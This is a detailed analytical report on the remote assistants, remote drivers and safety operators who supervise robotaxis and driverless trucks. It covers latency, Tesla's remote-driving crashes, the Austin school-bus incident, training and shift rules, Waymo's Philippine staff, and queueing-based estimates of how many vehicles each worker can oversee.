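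In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audit its remote assistance programme. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and checked, among other things, whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed AVSC's recommendations. Waymo's letter includes no error rate from the audit, so it is stronger evidence for Waymo's description of the job than for the quality of the advice.

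Tesla openly lets remote workers drive its cars, though it describes smaller steps that come first. A worker can give advice, change the car's path or destination, lock or unlock the doors, reboot the car's systems or move it a short way forwards or backwards. Direct control, at up to 10 mph, is the last step. The worker can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software first checks the connection and the health of the vehicle. It also limits acceleration. Tesla's reason is that the car would otherwise stay in an awkward position until someone reached it in person.

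Koopman draws the boundary between assistance and driving much closer to advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task, even if the ADS remains "in charge" of it. He has a point, because the driving task includes watching the road, and identifying the light is part of that. But SAE's definition of remote assistance allows for such information, and giving a single answer is far from sustained driving. The label matters less than what happens when the answer is wrong, which differs between remote assistance and remote driving.

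### Driving a car from another building

In full remote driving, cameras on the vehicle send live video over a mobile network to a control centre. A driver there watches the video on screens and operates controls that send commands back over the same network. A German regulation on this kind of driving has been in force since December 2025, according to *Germany*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

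Vay, a company from Berlin, rents out cars that are delivered by remote control. A remote driver brings the empty car to the customer, who drives it in the ordinary way, and afterwards a remote driver takes it away and parks it. Vay launched the paid service in Las Vegas in January 2024, because Germany did not yet offer a clear legal route, and counted more than 17,000 trips in the first 18 months (Vay, 2025). It says it was the first company allowed to drive cars remotely on public streets in Europe without a safety driver in the car.

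Vay's drivers operate cars remotely on city streets as a routine commercial service, but we can learn little from their work about supervising an ADS. A Vay driver is in control from the start of the trip and has seen everything the cameras have shown since then, whereas a remote driver who rescues a robotaxi takes over partway through, usually at a spot the software could not handle. Nexar (2026), which is supplying Vay with software to predict collisions, reports that Vay monitors its drivers continuously and schedules their breaks. Vay's stated aim is to drive more safely than a person in the car could, but neither company has offered crash figures to show that Vay has achieved this.

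In China, some robotaxi companies' staff reportedly drive the cars remotely, rather than giving advice as Waymo's and Zoox's staff do. The newsletter Changing Lanes names Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide as examples.

### What a fraction of a second costs

Latency here means only the time that information takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. It leaves out the time a request spends waiting for an assistant and the time the assistant spends thinking. The companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's staff give these one-way figures:

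| Company | Usual latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 (median) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 (median) | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more than distance, and notes that its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that Waymo's latency abroad is two-thirds higher than at home, which undermines the argument. The comparison does show that operating from abroad adds about a tenth of a second of delay. Whether this delay matters depends on what the remote worker is doing.

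The delay added by distance hardly matters when the remote worker only gives advice. If a reply takes several seconds, the person spends nearly all of that time looking and deciding. Moving the assistant from Manila to Michigan would shorten a five-second wait to about 4.8 seconds, counting both directions. The scene can change a lot in five seconds wherever the assistant is, so the ADS has to check every reply against the current view of the road. Zoox likewise calls latency a less critical measure for its system than for remote driving.

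Even a fast remote assistant takes seconds to reply, which is too slow to rely on for avoiding a crash, and Waymo says that requests are not meant to help with collision avoidance. Markey's office worries that milliseconds of latency could matter when a vehicle suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation, but the assistant's reply time would be a much bigger problem. The office makes a stronger point when it notes that pulling over after a lost connection assumes that the ADS can find a safe place to stop unaided.

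In remote driving, the delay affects every movement of the car. If video takes 300 milliseconds to reach the driver, the car has moved 1.3 metres at 10 mph, or 8.7 metres at 65 mph, by the time the driver sees a hazard. It keeps moving while the driver reacts and the command travels back. In Motional's figures, used here only as an example because Motional does not drive its cars remotely, sending the video and returning the command take 380 milliseconds in total. In that time a car travels 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 11 metres at 65 mph.

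Eleven metres adds little to the 120 to 157 metres that a car or truck needs to stop from that speed. But a driver also makes small steering corrections constantly, and with a delay, each one takes effect after the car has moved further along the road. The driver sees no response at first, turns the wheel further, and overshoots. A changing delay is probably worse than a steady one, because the driver can't learn to allow for it. May Mobility's worst-case latency is at least three and a half times its usual latency.

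Markey's office cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets an equivalent limit for remote assistance. By the 300-millisecond limit, one-way latency on some of the links in the table would already be too long for driving, or nearly so at bad moments. Low speed helps a great deal, because a car moving at Waymo's 2 mph travels only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds.

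Even with a perfect connection, a remote driver has less information than someone in the driver's seat. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists latency, limited awareness of the surroundings and the lack of physical feel for the vehicle as reasons for caution. A driver in the car can feel the wheels leave the tarmac, hear a scrape and lean forward to see round a pillar. A remote driver has only the camera views, on flat screens that make short distances hard to judge. A remote driver who joins late also has to work out from a still scene how the car got there and what is behind it. Waymo lets its assistants rewind the video for that reason, which they have time to do while answering a question but would not have while steering a moving car.

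### Five collisions under remote control

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. By the autumn of 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote worker was driving. Electrek described the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relayed Electrek's account of the other two.

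| Date and place | Speed | Situation | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | The ADS would not move forward, and the monitor in the car asked for help | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | The monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | The car had stopped on a dead-end street | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope |
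| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer lorry and a parked SUV | The SUV |
| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph | The car was passing through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that no passengers were aboard in the first two crashes or in the cars that crashed in August. Tesla's speed limit evidently kept the impacts mild but did not prevent them, even with a company employee in the car in the first two cases.

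The details fit the idea that remote drivers struggle to judge the space around the car. Three of the cars hit something at 2 mph or less, a speed at which a car moves only centimetres during the delay caused by latency. A driver who hits a parked SUV at walking pace or slower has more likely misjudged the gap than reacted too late. The stump was hidden, so a driver in the car might not have seen it either, but would have felt the car leave the road.

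Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote driving goes wrong. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, but this is true of any crash report. Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff take control, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analyst's reading of the same federal data, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, which means a remote driver was in control in nearly one in eight. That is a high share if direct control is the rare last resort that Tesla describes, though part of the reason must be that remote drivers take over in the most difficult situations.

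Until May 2026, Tesla had NHTSA black out the descriptions of all its robotaxi crashes. The structured data alone would not have been enough to identify all five crashes involving a remote driver, because according to Motorhead, Tesla left the remote driver out of the relevant field in two of the reports. It also recorded its ADS as engaged in all five. In the Houston report, Tesla wrote that the ADS "was being supported remotely", while the data field listed a remote operator.

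Markey had asked each company about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026 does not answer the question, although two of the five collisions had already happened. Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer, citing commercial confidentiality. Zoox referred Markey to its public crash reports. Only Motional said plainly that it had had no such incidents.

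Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. This is good evidence that the companies follow their rule against letting remote staff drive. Bad advice could still have contributed to a crash, because a remote assistant can give a wrong answer well before the impact and a short crash description may leave it out.

### When the car acts on a wrong answer

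Every company that Markey questioned told him its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the tactician was looking at an out-of-date image. Nuro said its system overrides inputs that could create a risk. Waymo said it tests every software release to check that its vehicles refuse unsafe paths.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law requires traffic in both directions to wait on a road like this one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the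 lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A sixth vehicle followed, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a stationary bus with its stop arms out would have looked much the same a quarter of a second earlier. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered as they did and has not yet determined a probable cause.

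Other Waymo cars had already passed Austin school buses. In December 2025 the company told NHTSA it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Another car passed a bus two days after this one, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March. Neither account mentions remote staff, so the ADS may have made some of these mistakes on its own. Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, but the Waymo had acted correctly until it requested help from a remote worker.

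The case shows how little the companies' claim covers, more than it contradicts the claim. When an assistant proposes a path, the ADS can use its own sensors to check whether the path is clear. The sensors measure where the kerb, the cyclist and the parked cars are, and if any of them is in the way, the ADS can reject the path without knowing why the assistant chose it.

The ADS has much less to check a reply against when its question is about what a scene means. It asks because its own evidence is inconclusive, and the reply is supposed to settle the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ADS puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 60%, and its engineers assume that assistants answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, a reply of "No" should then cut the chance to about 1.5%. The chance would still be 50% after that reply only if the ADS had put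 it at 99% beforehand, and then it would hardly have needed to ask. The road past the bus was also clear, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason not to drive on.

Koopman says a reported Waymo mishap involved his other example, the colour of a traffic light. That example works the same way, since a junction can be empty while the light is red.

A different rule might fix this, though more sensors would not. An assistant who wrongly says that a school bus's signals are active delays the car by a minute, but one who wrongly says that they are off may let it drive past children crossing the road. Engineers could therefore require a second assistant to confirm any answer that allows the car to proceed, or keep the car still for as long as its cameras detect anything resembling a stop arm, whatever the assistant replies. Either rule would mean more waiting, and a car that waits too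 often behind buses with their signals off becomes a nuisance.

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman goes further and calls the safety argument for on-demand hints "fundamentally broken", because companies treat the people who give the hints as irrelevant to safety. That is too sweeping for suggested paths, which the ADS can check, but he is largely right about questions on lights, signals and stop arms. A company that relies on assistants' answers to such questions should include their errors in the vehicle's error rate. Waymo tests samples of its assistants' work for correctness, so it could probably estimate their error rate for school buses, but it did not give Markey an estimate.

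## What skills and training do these jobs demand?

Under Waymo's rules, the assistant who misread the school bus in Austin would have passed a test on that type of question, held a valid driving licence and kept a clean record for at least five years. Few of Waymo's competitors describe stricter requirements. Whether such requirements select the right people, or give them the right training, depends on the work, which differs a good deal between supervisors in the vehicle and those in the operations centre.

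### What carries over from driving

A safety operator has to keep watching while nothing happens, know the ADS well enough to recognise when to take over, and then do so quickly and correctly. Ordinary driving is good practice for taking over, since the wheel and pedals are the same, but poor practice for watching, because steering helps a driver stay attentive and an operator usually isn't steering. Operators can get to know the ADS only by spending time in the vehicle they will supervise. Previous driving experience is more useful in a truck, because an experienced truck driver already has the required commercial licence and is used to braking early and checking loads carefully, as the job demands.

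Remote assistants never touch the controls, so they don't need many of a skilled driver's abilities. They have to make sense of a street from camera images, often without having seen the preceding minutes, and apply the traffic rules of a city they may never have visited. They also have to choose the right tool and recognise when a problem is beyond them. Driving experience helps them read the scene, because someone who has driven through a lot of roadworks knows what a worker's raised hand probably means. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which affect how well they can judge the colour of a light or the width of a gap. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional has exempted a few assistants from its licence requirement because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. That is reasonable if the job requires understanding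 traffic but not handling a car.

After a crash, as in Santa Monica, the work is closer to an emergency dispatcher's than to driving.

The companies look for different backgrounds in their assistants. May Mobility requires experience in remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field. Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing or in vehicles and know the local traffic laws. Aurora has retrained some of its own truck operators. None of them gave Markey evidence that its preferred background leads to better answers.

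### What the companies require

The table summarises what the seven companies' letters contain about remote workers. Motional's exemption comes from its later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | Licence and driving record | Drug and alcohol tests | Training | Sign-off and retraining | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence; five years' driving history; clean record | At hiring; on suspicion | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice | Skill assessments | 12 hours, day or night |
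| May Mobility | US licence; driving history check | None described; questionnaire on rest and sobriety before each shift | Multi-day bootcamp, simulation, closed roads, public roads | Scored certification; coaching after errors | 7 hours 45 minutes, daytime |
| Motional | US licence, with a few exemptions | On signs of impairment | About 60 days | Regular further training | Not given |
| Nuro | US licence; clean record | Regular | No details | No details | Not given |
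| Tesla | US licence for three years; clean record | At hiring; random; on suspicion; after accidents | Classroom, behind the wheel, simulated cases | Team lead signs off; coaching if an audit finds a gap | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | US or Philippine licence; five years' clean record | At hiring; random; on suspicion | Lectures, shadowing, simulation, supervised live work | Test for each type of request; recertification every six months | About nine hours, day or night |
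| Zoox | Valid licence; driving record check | At hiring | No length given; more for new tools or areas | Regular tests and audits | Not given |

Waymo's trainees attend lectures on what the automated driving system can do, watch experienced colleagues and practise on recordings of real events. They then handle live requests under supervision. Each type of request has its own certification test, so a new assistant can start with simple questions, such as whether a cabin is clean, long before they are allowed to suggest a path round an obstacle. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification as soon as they make a mistake, and they must retrain before returning to live work.

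At May Mobility, assessors score trainees on company policy and on their performance in simulation. Those who pass then guide a real vehicle, first off public roads and then on them, under supervision. When an assistant handles a live session badly, the company recreates the session as a simulation for training.

Tesla's remote workers, who may have to drive a car from a distance, train in the classroom and behind the wheel. After they practise on simulated cases, a team lead evaluates them again and decides whether they can work with live vehicles. Aurora's trainees take courses and shadow colleagues before moving on to what the company calls assisted practice.

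Only Motional gives the length of its whole programme, which is roughly 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work. That is much longer than the minimum of three weeks' training that the safety operator in Tempe had received. But a longer course isn't necessarily better, and the letters include no pass rates or test scores.

Waymo has the most detailed drug-testing rule. It tests 45% of its assistants at random every three months. If each draw is independent, an assistant has about a 9% chance (0.55⁴) of going a year without a random test.

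Waymo and Motional both measure how quickly assistants handle requests and whether they handle them correctly or successfully. The drawback of measuring speed is that an assistant in a hurry may answer before looking properly. In Austin, looking for another ten seconds would have had almost no downside.

The companies have published less about the people in the vehicles. In Philadelphia, Waymo's operators keep their hands off the wheel during testing but must be ready to grab it at once, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026). Waymo calls them trained specialists. California already requires anyone supervising a test vehicle to hold the right class of licence for it, so the supervisor of a test truck must have a truck driver's licence.

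None of the seven letters gives a wage for remote workers. Interiano comes closest, telling Markey that Aurora's assistants are employees with benefits who can earn an annual bonus and company shares.

### Twelve hours, or a break every 75 minutes

Aurora's trucks run day and night, and its assistants cover them in 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week (36 or 48 hours). They must leave their desks for lunch and all other breaks, but Aurora didn't give Markey a break schedule.

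May Mobility's assistants take 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch, and the latest shift ends at 6 pm. Excluding lunch, they get 8 minutes of rest per hour of work. That is only slightly more than the 7.5 minutes under AVSC's baseline for people in the vehicle, which is 15 minutes for every two hours. The main difference is that May Mobility's breaks come more often.

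A break every 75 minutes should help with fatigue from the task itself, but it does little for lack of sleep in the tenth hour of a night shift. Shorter shifts address that problem, and May Mobility largely avoids it by working in the daytime. Aurora has to work nights, but three eight-hour shifts would cover them as well as two 12-hour ones. Longer shifts do mean fewer handovers and more full days off to recover.

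The evidence for regular breaks is stronger than the evidence for any particular shift length, and little of it concerns remote assistants. The vigilance studies described earlier involve continuous watching, whereas an assistant answers separate questions. The danger for assistants may be a sudden request after a long wait, or many requests in a row. The companies log these sessions and could check whether errors increase towards the end of a shift, but none gave Markey such an analysis.

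Managing fatigue also depends on whether workers admit they are tired. Waymo's assistants can log out at any time, and software passes their work to somebody else. May Mobility takes tired assistants off duty without disciplining them, and Aurora bans retaliation against anyone who reports fatigue. Tesla doesn't require remote workers to continue if they report fatigue, but it may dismiss people for drowsiness on duty, which gives someone who has already nodded off briefly a reason not to report it.

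### Does the training work?

No published study appears to have measured whether training makes remote assistants' answers more accurate. There is only slightly more evidence on training safety operators, though the simulator experiment with the owner's-manual information suggests that written instructions alone are not enough.

The best measurements come from remote driving, which is a different job from supervising a self-driving vehicle. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) analysed more than 24,000 km driven by 14 of Vay's remote drivers in Las Vegas. Two of the three researchers worked for Vay, which supported the study. The drivers used streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather. All had held licences for years, but Hans and colleagues consider ordinary driving experience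 insufficient for the job. Vay's trainees first learn to cope with delay and lost connections on a private site, then drive on public roads with a safety driver in the car, and finally learn the streets where they will work.

Abrupt steering, braking and acceleration became less common over roughly the first 600 km. Average speed, which Hans and colleagues call efficiency, rose for about 300 km and levelled off from about 400 km, at about 21 to 25 km/h. Because this measures only speed, part of the rise may reflect confidence more than skill. At 21 to 25 km/h, 400 km takes between 16 and 19 hours.

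*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) uses a better measure, the number of times the safety driver in the car had to intervene. Interventions were most common among remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience and fell markedly after 500 km. Some of the drop could be due to weaker drivers leaving before they reached 500 km, but the pattern is a good reason to keep a safety driver in the car while a remote driver learns.

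Tesla's remote workers would need about 25 hours of continuous driving to cover 400 km at the 10 mph limit, and each rescue may involve driving only a few metres. They are unlikely ever to get that much practice on the job, so they would need to get it in training.

Hans and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train drivers for a specific area. Drivers with such training made a sharp left steering movement once every 110 km, compared with once every 19 km for drivers without it. The two groups had similar experience but drove in very different places. The trained group covered 1,833 km on a network with only 9 km of street, or about 200 times its length, while the untrained group covered 1,670 km on a network of 1,767 km. The trained drivers would have got to know their streets even without a course. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that the areas differed in traffic and road design,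 and argue that the long distances even this out. But driving the same 9 km more often can't remove those differences. One of their figures must also be wrong, because they report a median of 1.63 metres per second squared for the trained group's sharp left movements while counting only those above 2.9.

In another comparison, drivers who had studied every section of road braked more gently than drivers who had trained on representative scenarios. But the first group did 77% of its driving after passing 500 km of experience, compared with only 9% for the second. Hans and colleagues accept that this gap in experience may explain part of the difference in braking. They recommend scenario training for most streets and detailed training for difficult ones such as the Las Vegas Strip. This compromise is sensible, but their data don't show that it works.

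Other research mostly tests beginners. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of guiding a vehicle past roadworks with 23 young participants, and notes that data on prolonged exposure are still needed. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people, mostly students, drove a full-size vehicle remotely round an obstacle course three times, in sessions of about 45 minutes. Thirteen of them had little or no experience. Employers can use such studies to compare screens and controls, but not to decide how long a training course should last.

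### What an audit can check

Without results, Waymo relies on the TÜV SÜD audit, which also covered cybersecurity and training. The auditors watched some of the training. In Waymo's (2025) announcement, Bijoy Bhaskaran of TÜV SÜD said the audit's purpose was to demonstrate that the procedures were rigorous and provide evidence that they had been implemented.

An audit of this kind can show that Waymo follows its own rules, such as requiring the right certification to answer a question, but not that certified people answer correctly often enough, because the test at the end of training could be too easy. Waymo announced the result about two months before an assistant gave the wrong answer in Austin. That one mistake doesn't discredit the audit, which was no guarantee against errors. To judge the training, an auditor would have to compare a large sample of answers with what was on the road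 and report the errors for each type of question.

### The assistants in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Markey objected that they might receive information late, be unfamiliar with American roads and expose the cars to cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). He also accused the company of replacing taxi drivers while "shipping those jobs overseas" (The Washington Times, 2026). Republican congressman Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate.

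Waymo then told Markey that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time and that about half of its assistants are in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines hold Philippine licences. In his report, Markey called this an "unprecedented safety risk", because a foreign licence doesn't show that its holder knows US traffic rules. The other six companies keep all their assistants in the United States.

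Waymo says it trains its overseas assistants itself on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. It hires them through contractors but supervises them directly. They need a clean driving record and roughly upper-intermediate English (level B2 on the European scale). Like their US colleagues, they take drug tests and retrain every six months. Only the US team handles emergencies, but Waymo did not tell Markey whether its Philippine assistants may answer questions about school buses.

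A US licence is a weak test of whether an assistant knows the relevant traffic rules, though Markey is right that rules differ between countries. States issue licences and write their own traffic laws, so an assistant in Michigan answering a question about a Texas street also depends on Waymo's training. Familiarity is a stronger argument for US staff. Someone who has driven in the United States for years has seen many school buses with their stop arms out, while someone who learned to drive in Manila may have seen none, and a course may not make up for that.

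The wrong answer in Austin came from Michigan, but one case can't show which centre makes more mistakes. Waymo could largely settle the argument by publishing error rates for its US and Philippine centres on the same types of question.

The security objection doesn't depend on error rates. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, worries about people abroad watching live footage of Washington. Waymo, which still used staff in the Philippines at the end of August 2026, replied that its cars can refuse unsafe guidance, which addresses the risk of sabotage but not the risk of someone watching the footage.

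California's legislature considered a licence rule for remote assistants and then dropped it. As it stood in June 2026, SB 1246 would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The Reason Foundation criticised the requirement as arbitrary in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, arguing that the bill ignored how much the two jobs differ. The final law, which takes effect in July 2028, applies the rule only to remote drivers and accepts any licence valid in California, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). This part of the law therefore doesn't affect Waymo's assistants in the Philippines.

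A bill in Congress is stricter about trucks. It would require everyone who remotely assists, dispatches or drives a driverless truck to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Aurora already meets that condition.

### Ways in for former drivers

The most direct move for a truck driver is to become a safety operator in the cab, because the licence and handling skills transfer at once. Interiano told Markey that Aurora had cross-trained some of its vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote assistants, but he did not say how many. These operators know things that a car driver doesn't, such as how much room a trailer needs to get round a closed lane, and they have already seen how Aurora's ADS behaves on the road.

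Aurora requires only an ordinary licence for remote assistance, so truckers compete with anyone who has a clean record and good computer skills. These jobs are all in Coppell, Texas, or Pittsburgh, so a driver who lives elsewhere would have to move. Ride-hailing drivers have the best chance at Tesla, which seeks out their experience. May Mobility prefers applicants with a degree, which would put many former drivers at a disadvantage.

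Some retraining prepares people for maintenance rather than supervision. Aurora also helped launch a programme with On the Road Garage, a Dallas training group, that teaches diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair. Its graduates would maintain self-driving vehicles, a job in which driving experience matters less than skill with tools.

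## How many vehicles can one remote worker look after?

Waymo's remote assistants work from a shared pool, so none of them has a fixed group of cars. The supervision ratio, the number of vehicles in service for each remote worker on duty, is therefore an average across the fleet, not the number of cars any one worker is watching.

The number of vehicles one worker can look after depends on how often each vehicle requests help, how long a request takes and how long a vehicle can reasonably wait. It also depends on whether requests arrive at random or all together, a factor companies rarely mention when they quote a ratio of vehicles to workers.

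All of this concerns remote assistants. A remote driver can handle only one vehicle at a time, and someone watching live video from 40 cars for mistakes would face a much worse version of the vigilance problem.

### The arithmetic of a queue

The basic workload is a product of three numbers:

people busy = active vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × hours per request

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 active vehicles, each vehicle requests help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On average, 1,000 × 1 × 1/60, or about 16.7, assistants would be busy at any moment.

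Seventeen assistants could just about do this work, but the vehicles would often wait. Requests sometimes come several at once, and a team with almost no spare time takes a long while to clear the queue. The Erlang C model, named after a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges, is the standard tool for working out how much spare time a team needs. It assumes that requests arrive independently and vary in length, that anyone on duty can take the next one, and that nobody gives up waiting.

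Write *a* for the workload, *n* for the number of assistants and *h* for the average time per request. The chance that a request has to wait is C = X / (S + X), where X is (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a) and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to n − 1. The average wait is then C × h / (n − a). For the invented fleet, the model gives these results:

| Assistants on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait at all | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 seconds |
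|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | 91% | 163 seconds | 86% |
| 18 | 93% | 67% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 6 seconds | 19% |
| 23 | 72% | 10% | 1 second | 4% |
| 25 | 67% | 4% | 0.3 seconds | 1% |

To start on 95% of requests within 10 seconds, a company would need 23 assistants on duty at all times, or one for every 43 vehicles. Staffing each desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the company would need about 97 employees before allowing for holidays, sickness and breaks.

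The ratio also improves as a fleet grows, even if each car needs help just as often, because a large team can absorb random bunches of requests that would overwhelm a small one. With 100 vehicles and the same request rate, the company would need five assistants to meet the same target, or one for every 20 vehicles. With 10,000 vehicles it would need about 178, or one for every 56. If a company's ratio doubles, the cause may be better software or just a larger fleet.

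Real operations depart from the model's assumptions in ways that can make waits shorter or longer. Waymo's cars often resolve a question while they wait, which shortens the queue. But a car with a hard question may have to wait while assistants certified only for easy ones sit idle.

### How busy a person should be

People become less accurate when they are very busy, but the model treats an assistant who is busy 98% of the time as no less accurate than one who is busy half the time. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports a test of this effect with 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and their grasp of the situation were significantly worse with 16. The paper proposes that performance starts to fall when a person is busy more than about 70% of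 the time.

An operator who follows the same 16 missiles throughout has a different task from an assistant who sees each street for the first time, but the 70% threshold is still a useful warning. In the example, the workload is slightly above the threshold with 23 assistants and would be below it with 25. Adding two people would barely shorten waiting times, but it may lead to more careful answers.

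Some of the companies track workload. Waymo told Markey that it has a wellness programme that assesses "cognitive overload", and Zoox wrote that it monitors in real time how busy its tacticians are, but neither gave him a limit.

### When everything asks at once

If a citywide event makes every vehicle request help ten times an hour, about 167 assistants are needed just to keep pace. The 23 who were coping comfortably a few minutes earlier can answer only 23 of the 167 requests arriving each minute.

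The queue eventually levels off because stopped cars make no new requests for help. If each car waits until it gets an answer, the assistants release 23 cars a minute, and each drives for six minutes on average before it needs help again. Only about 138 of the 1,000 cars are moving at any moment. The rest are stopped in the street, and each waits about 36 minutes before an assistant spends one minute answering its request.

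A company can respond by changing any part of the formula. According to Zoox's letter, when its tacticians are too busy, the company brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available. A company can also move requests to another centre, which helps if only one centre is short of people. Taking cars off the road is often faster than adding staff, since a company can't quickly train and certify another 144 assistants. The most effective change is to stop the cars from sending requests, but only if they can drive safely without help.

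### What the companies' ratios count

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles for each worker. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, and many other combinations would produce the same ratio, such as two requests an hour lasting 30 seconds each.

The Chinese company WeRide (2026) told investors in March that each assistant now looked after 40 vehicles, up from 10 in 2024, which made labour costs "marginal". It was describing its Chinese business, and the figures for other markets are lower. In an earlier call, WeRide (2025) gave a medium-term target of 10 vehicles per assistant for Abu Dhabi. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report that draws on an industry newsletter, puts the company at three vehicles per operator in Saudi Arabia and its competitor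 Pony.ai at 20.

Cruise said in November 2023 that it had been using roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It has since closed its robotaxi service.

| Company and place | Vehicles per remote worker | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, worldwide | 43 | February 2026 | Whole fleet divided by everyone on duty, including the incident team |
| WeRide, China | 40 | March 2026 | Company statement |
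| WeRide, Abu Dhabi | 10 | 2025 | Company's target, not a result |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 | March 2026 | Trade press |
| Pony.ai | 20 | March 2026 | Trade press, second-hand |
| Cruise, United States | 15 to 20 | 2023 | Company statement about driverless operation |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking companies. WeRide runs the same kind of vehicle in Guangzhou and Riyadh, so the gap between 40 vehicles per assistant and three is probably due more to the age and size of each service, and perhaps to what local regulators expect, than to how well the cars drive. WeRide's Chinese fleet had reached about 1,000 vehicles by the end of April, according to WeRide (2026), and would need 25 assistants on duty at one per 40 vehicles. Some of the improvement since 2024 could come from pooling requests across a larger fleet.

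Waymo's figure of 43 is too high as a supervision ratio, because some of the 3,000 cars are always charging, being cleaned or parked. The mileage allows a rough correction. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles every hour. If a car in service averages 15 mph, including stops and pick-ups, about 1,590 cars are on the road on average, and the ratio is about 23. It would be 34 at 10 mph and 17 at 20 mph. Leaving out the incident team would raise these figures, but Waymo has not disclosed how many of the 70 workers belong to it.

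Nobody can update the figure either. Entrepreneur reported that Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas by the summer of 2026, but did not say how many remote assistants it had then.

### Seventy people and four million miles

The staffing and mileage figures that Waymo published together put an upper limit on how much human help its cars could have received. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff work 70 × 168, or 11,760, hours a week. If every request took one minute and nobody was ever idle, they could answer 705,600 requests a week. That is at most one answered request for every 5.7 of the four million miles driven each week, or 1.8 for each of the 400,000 weekly trips.

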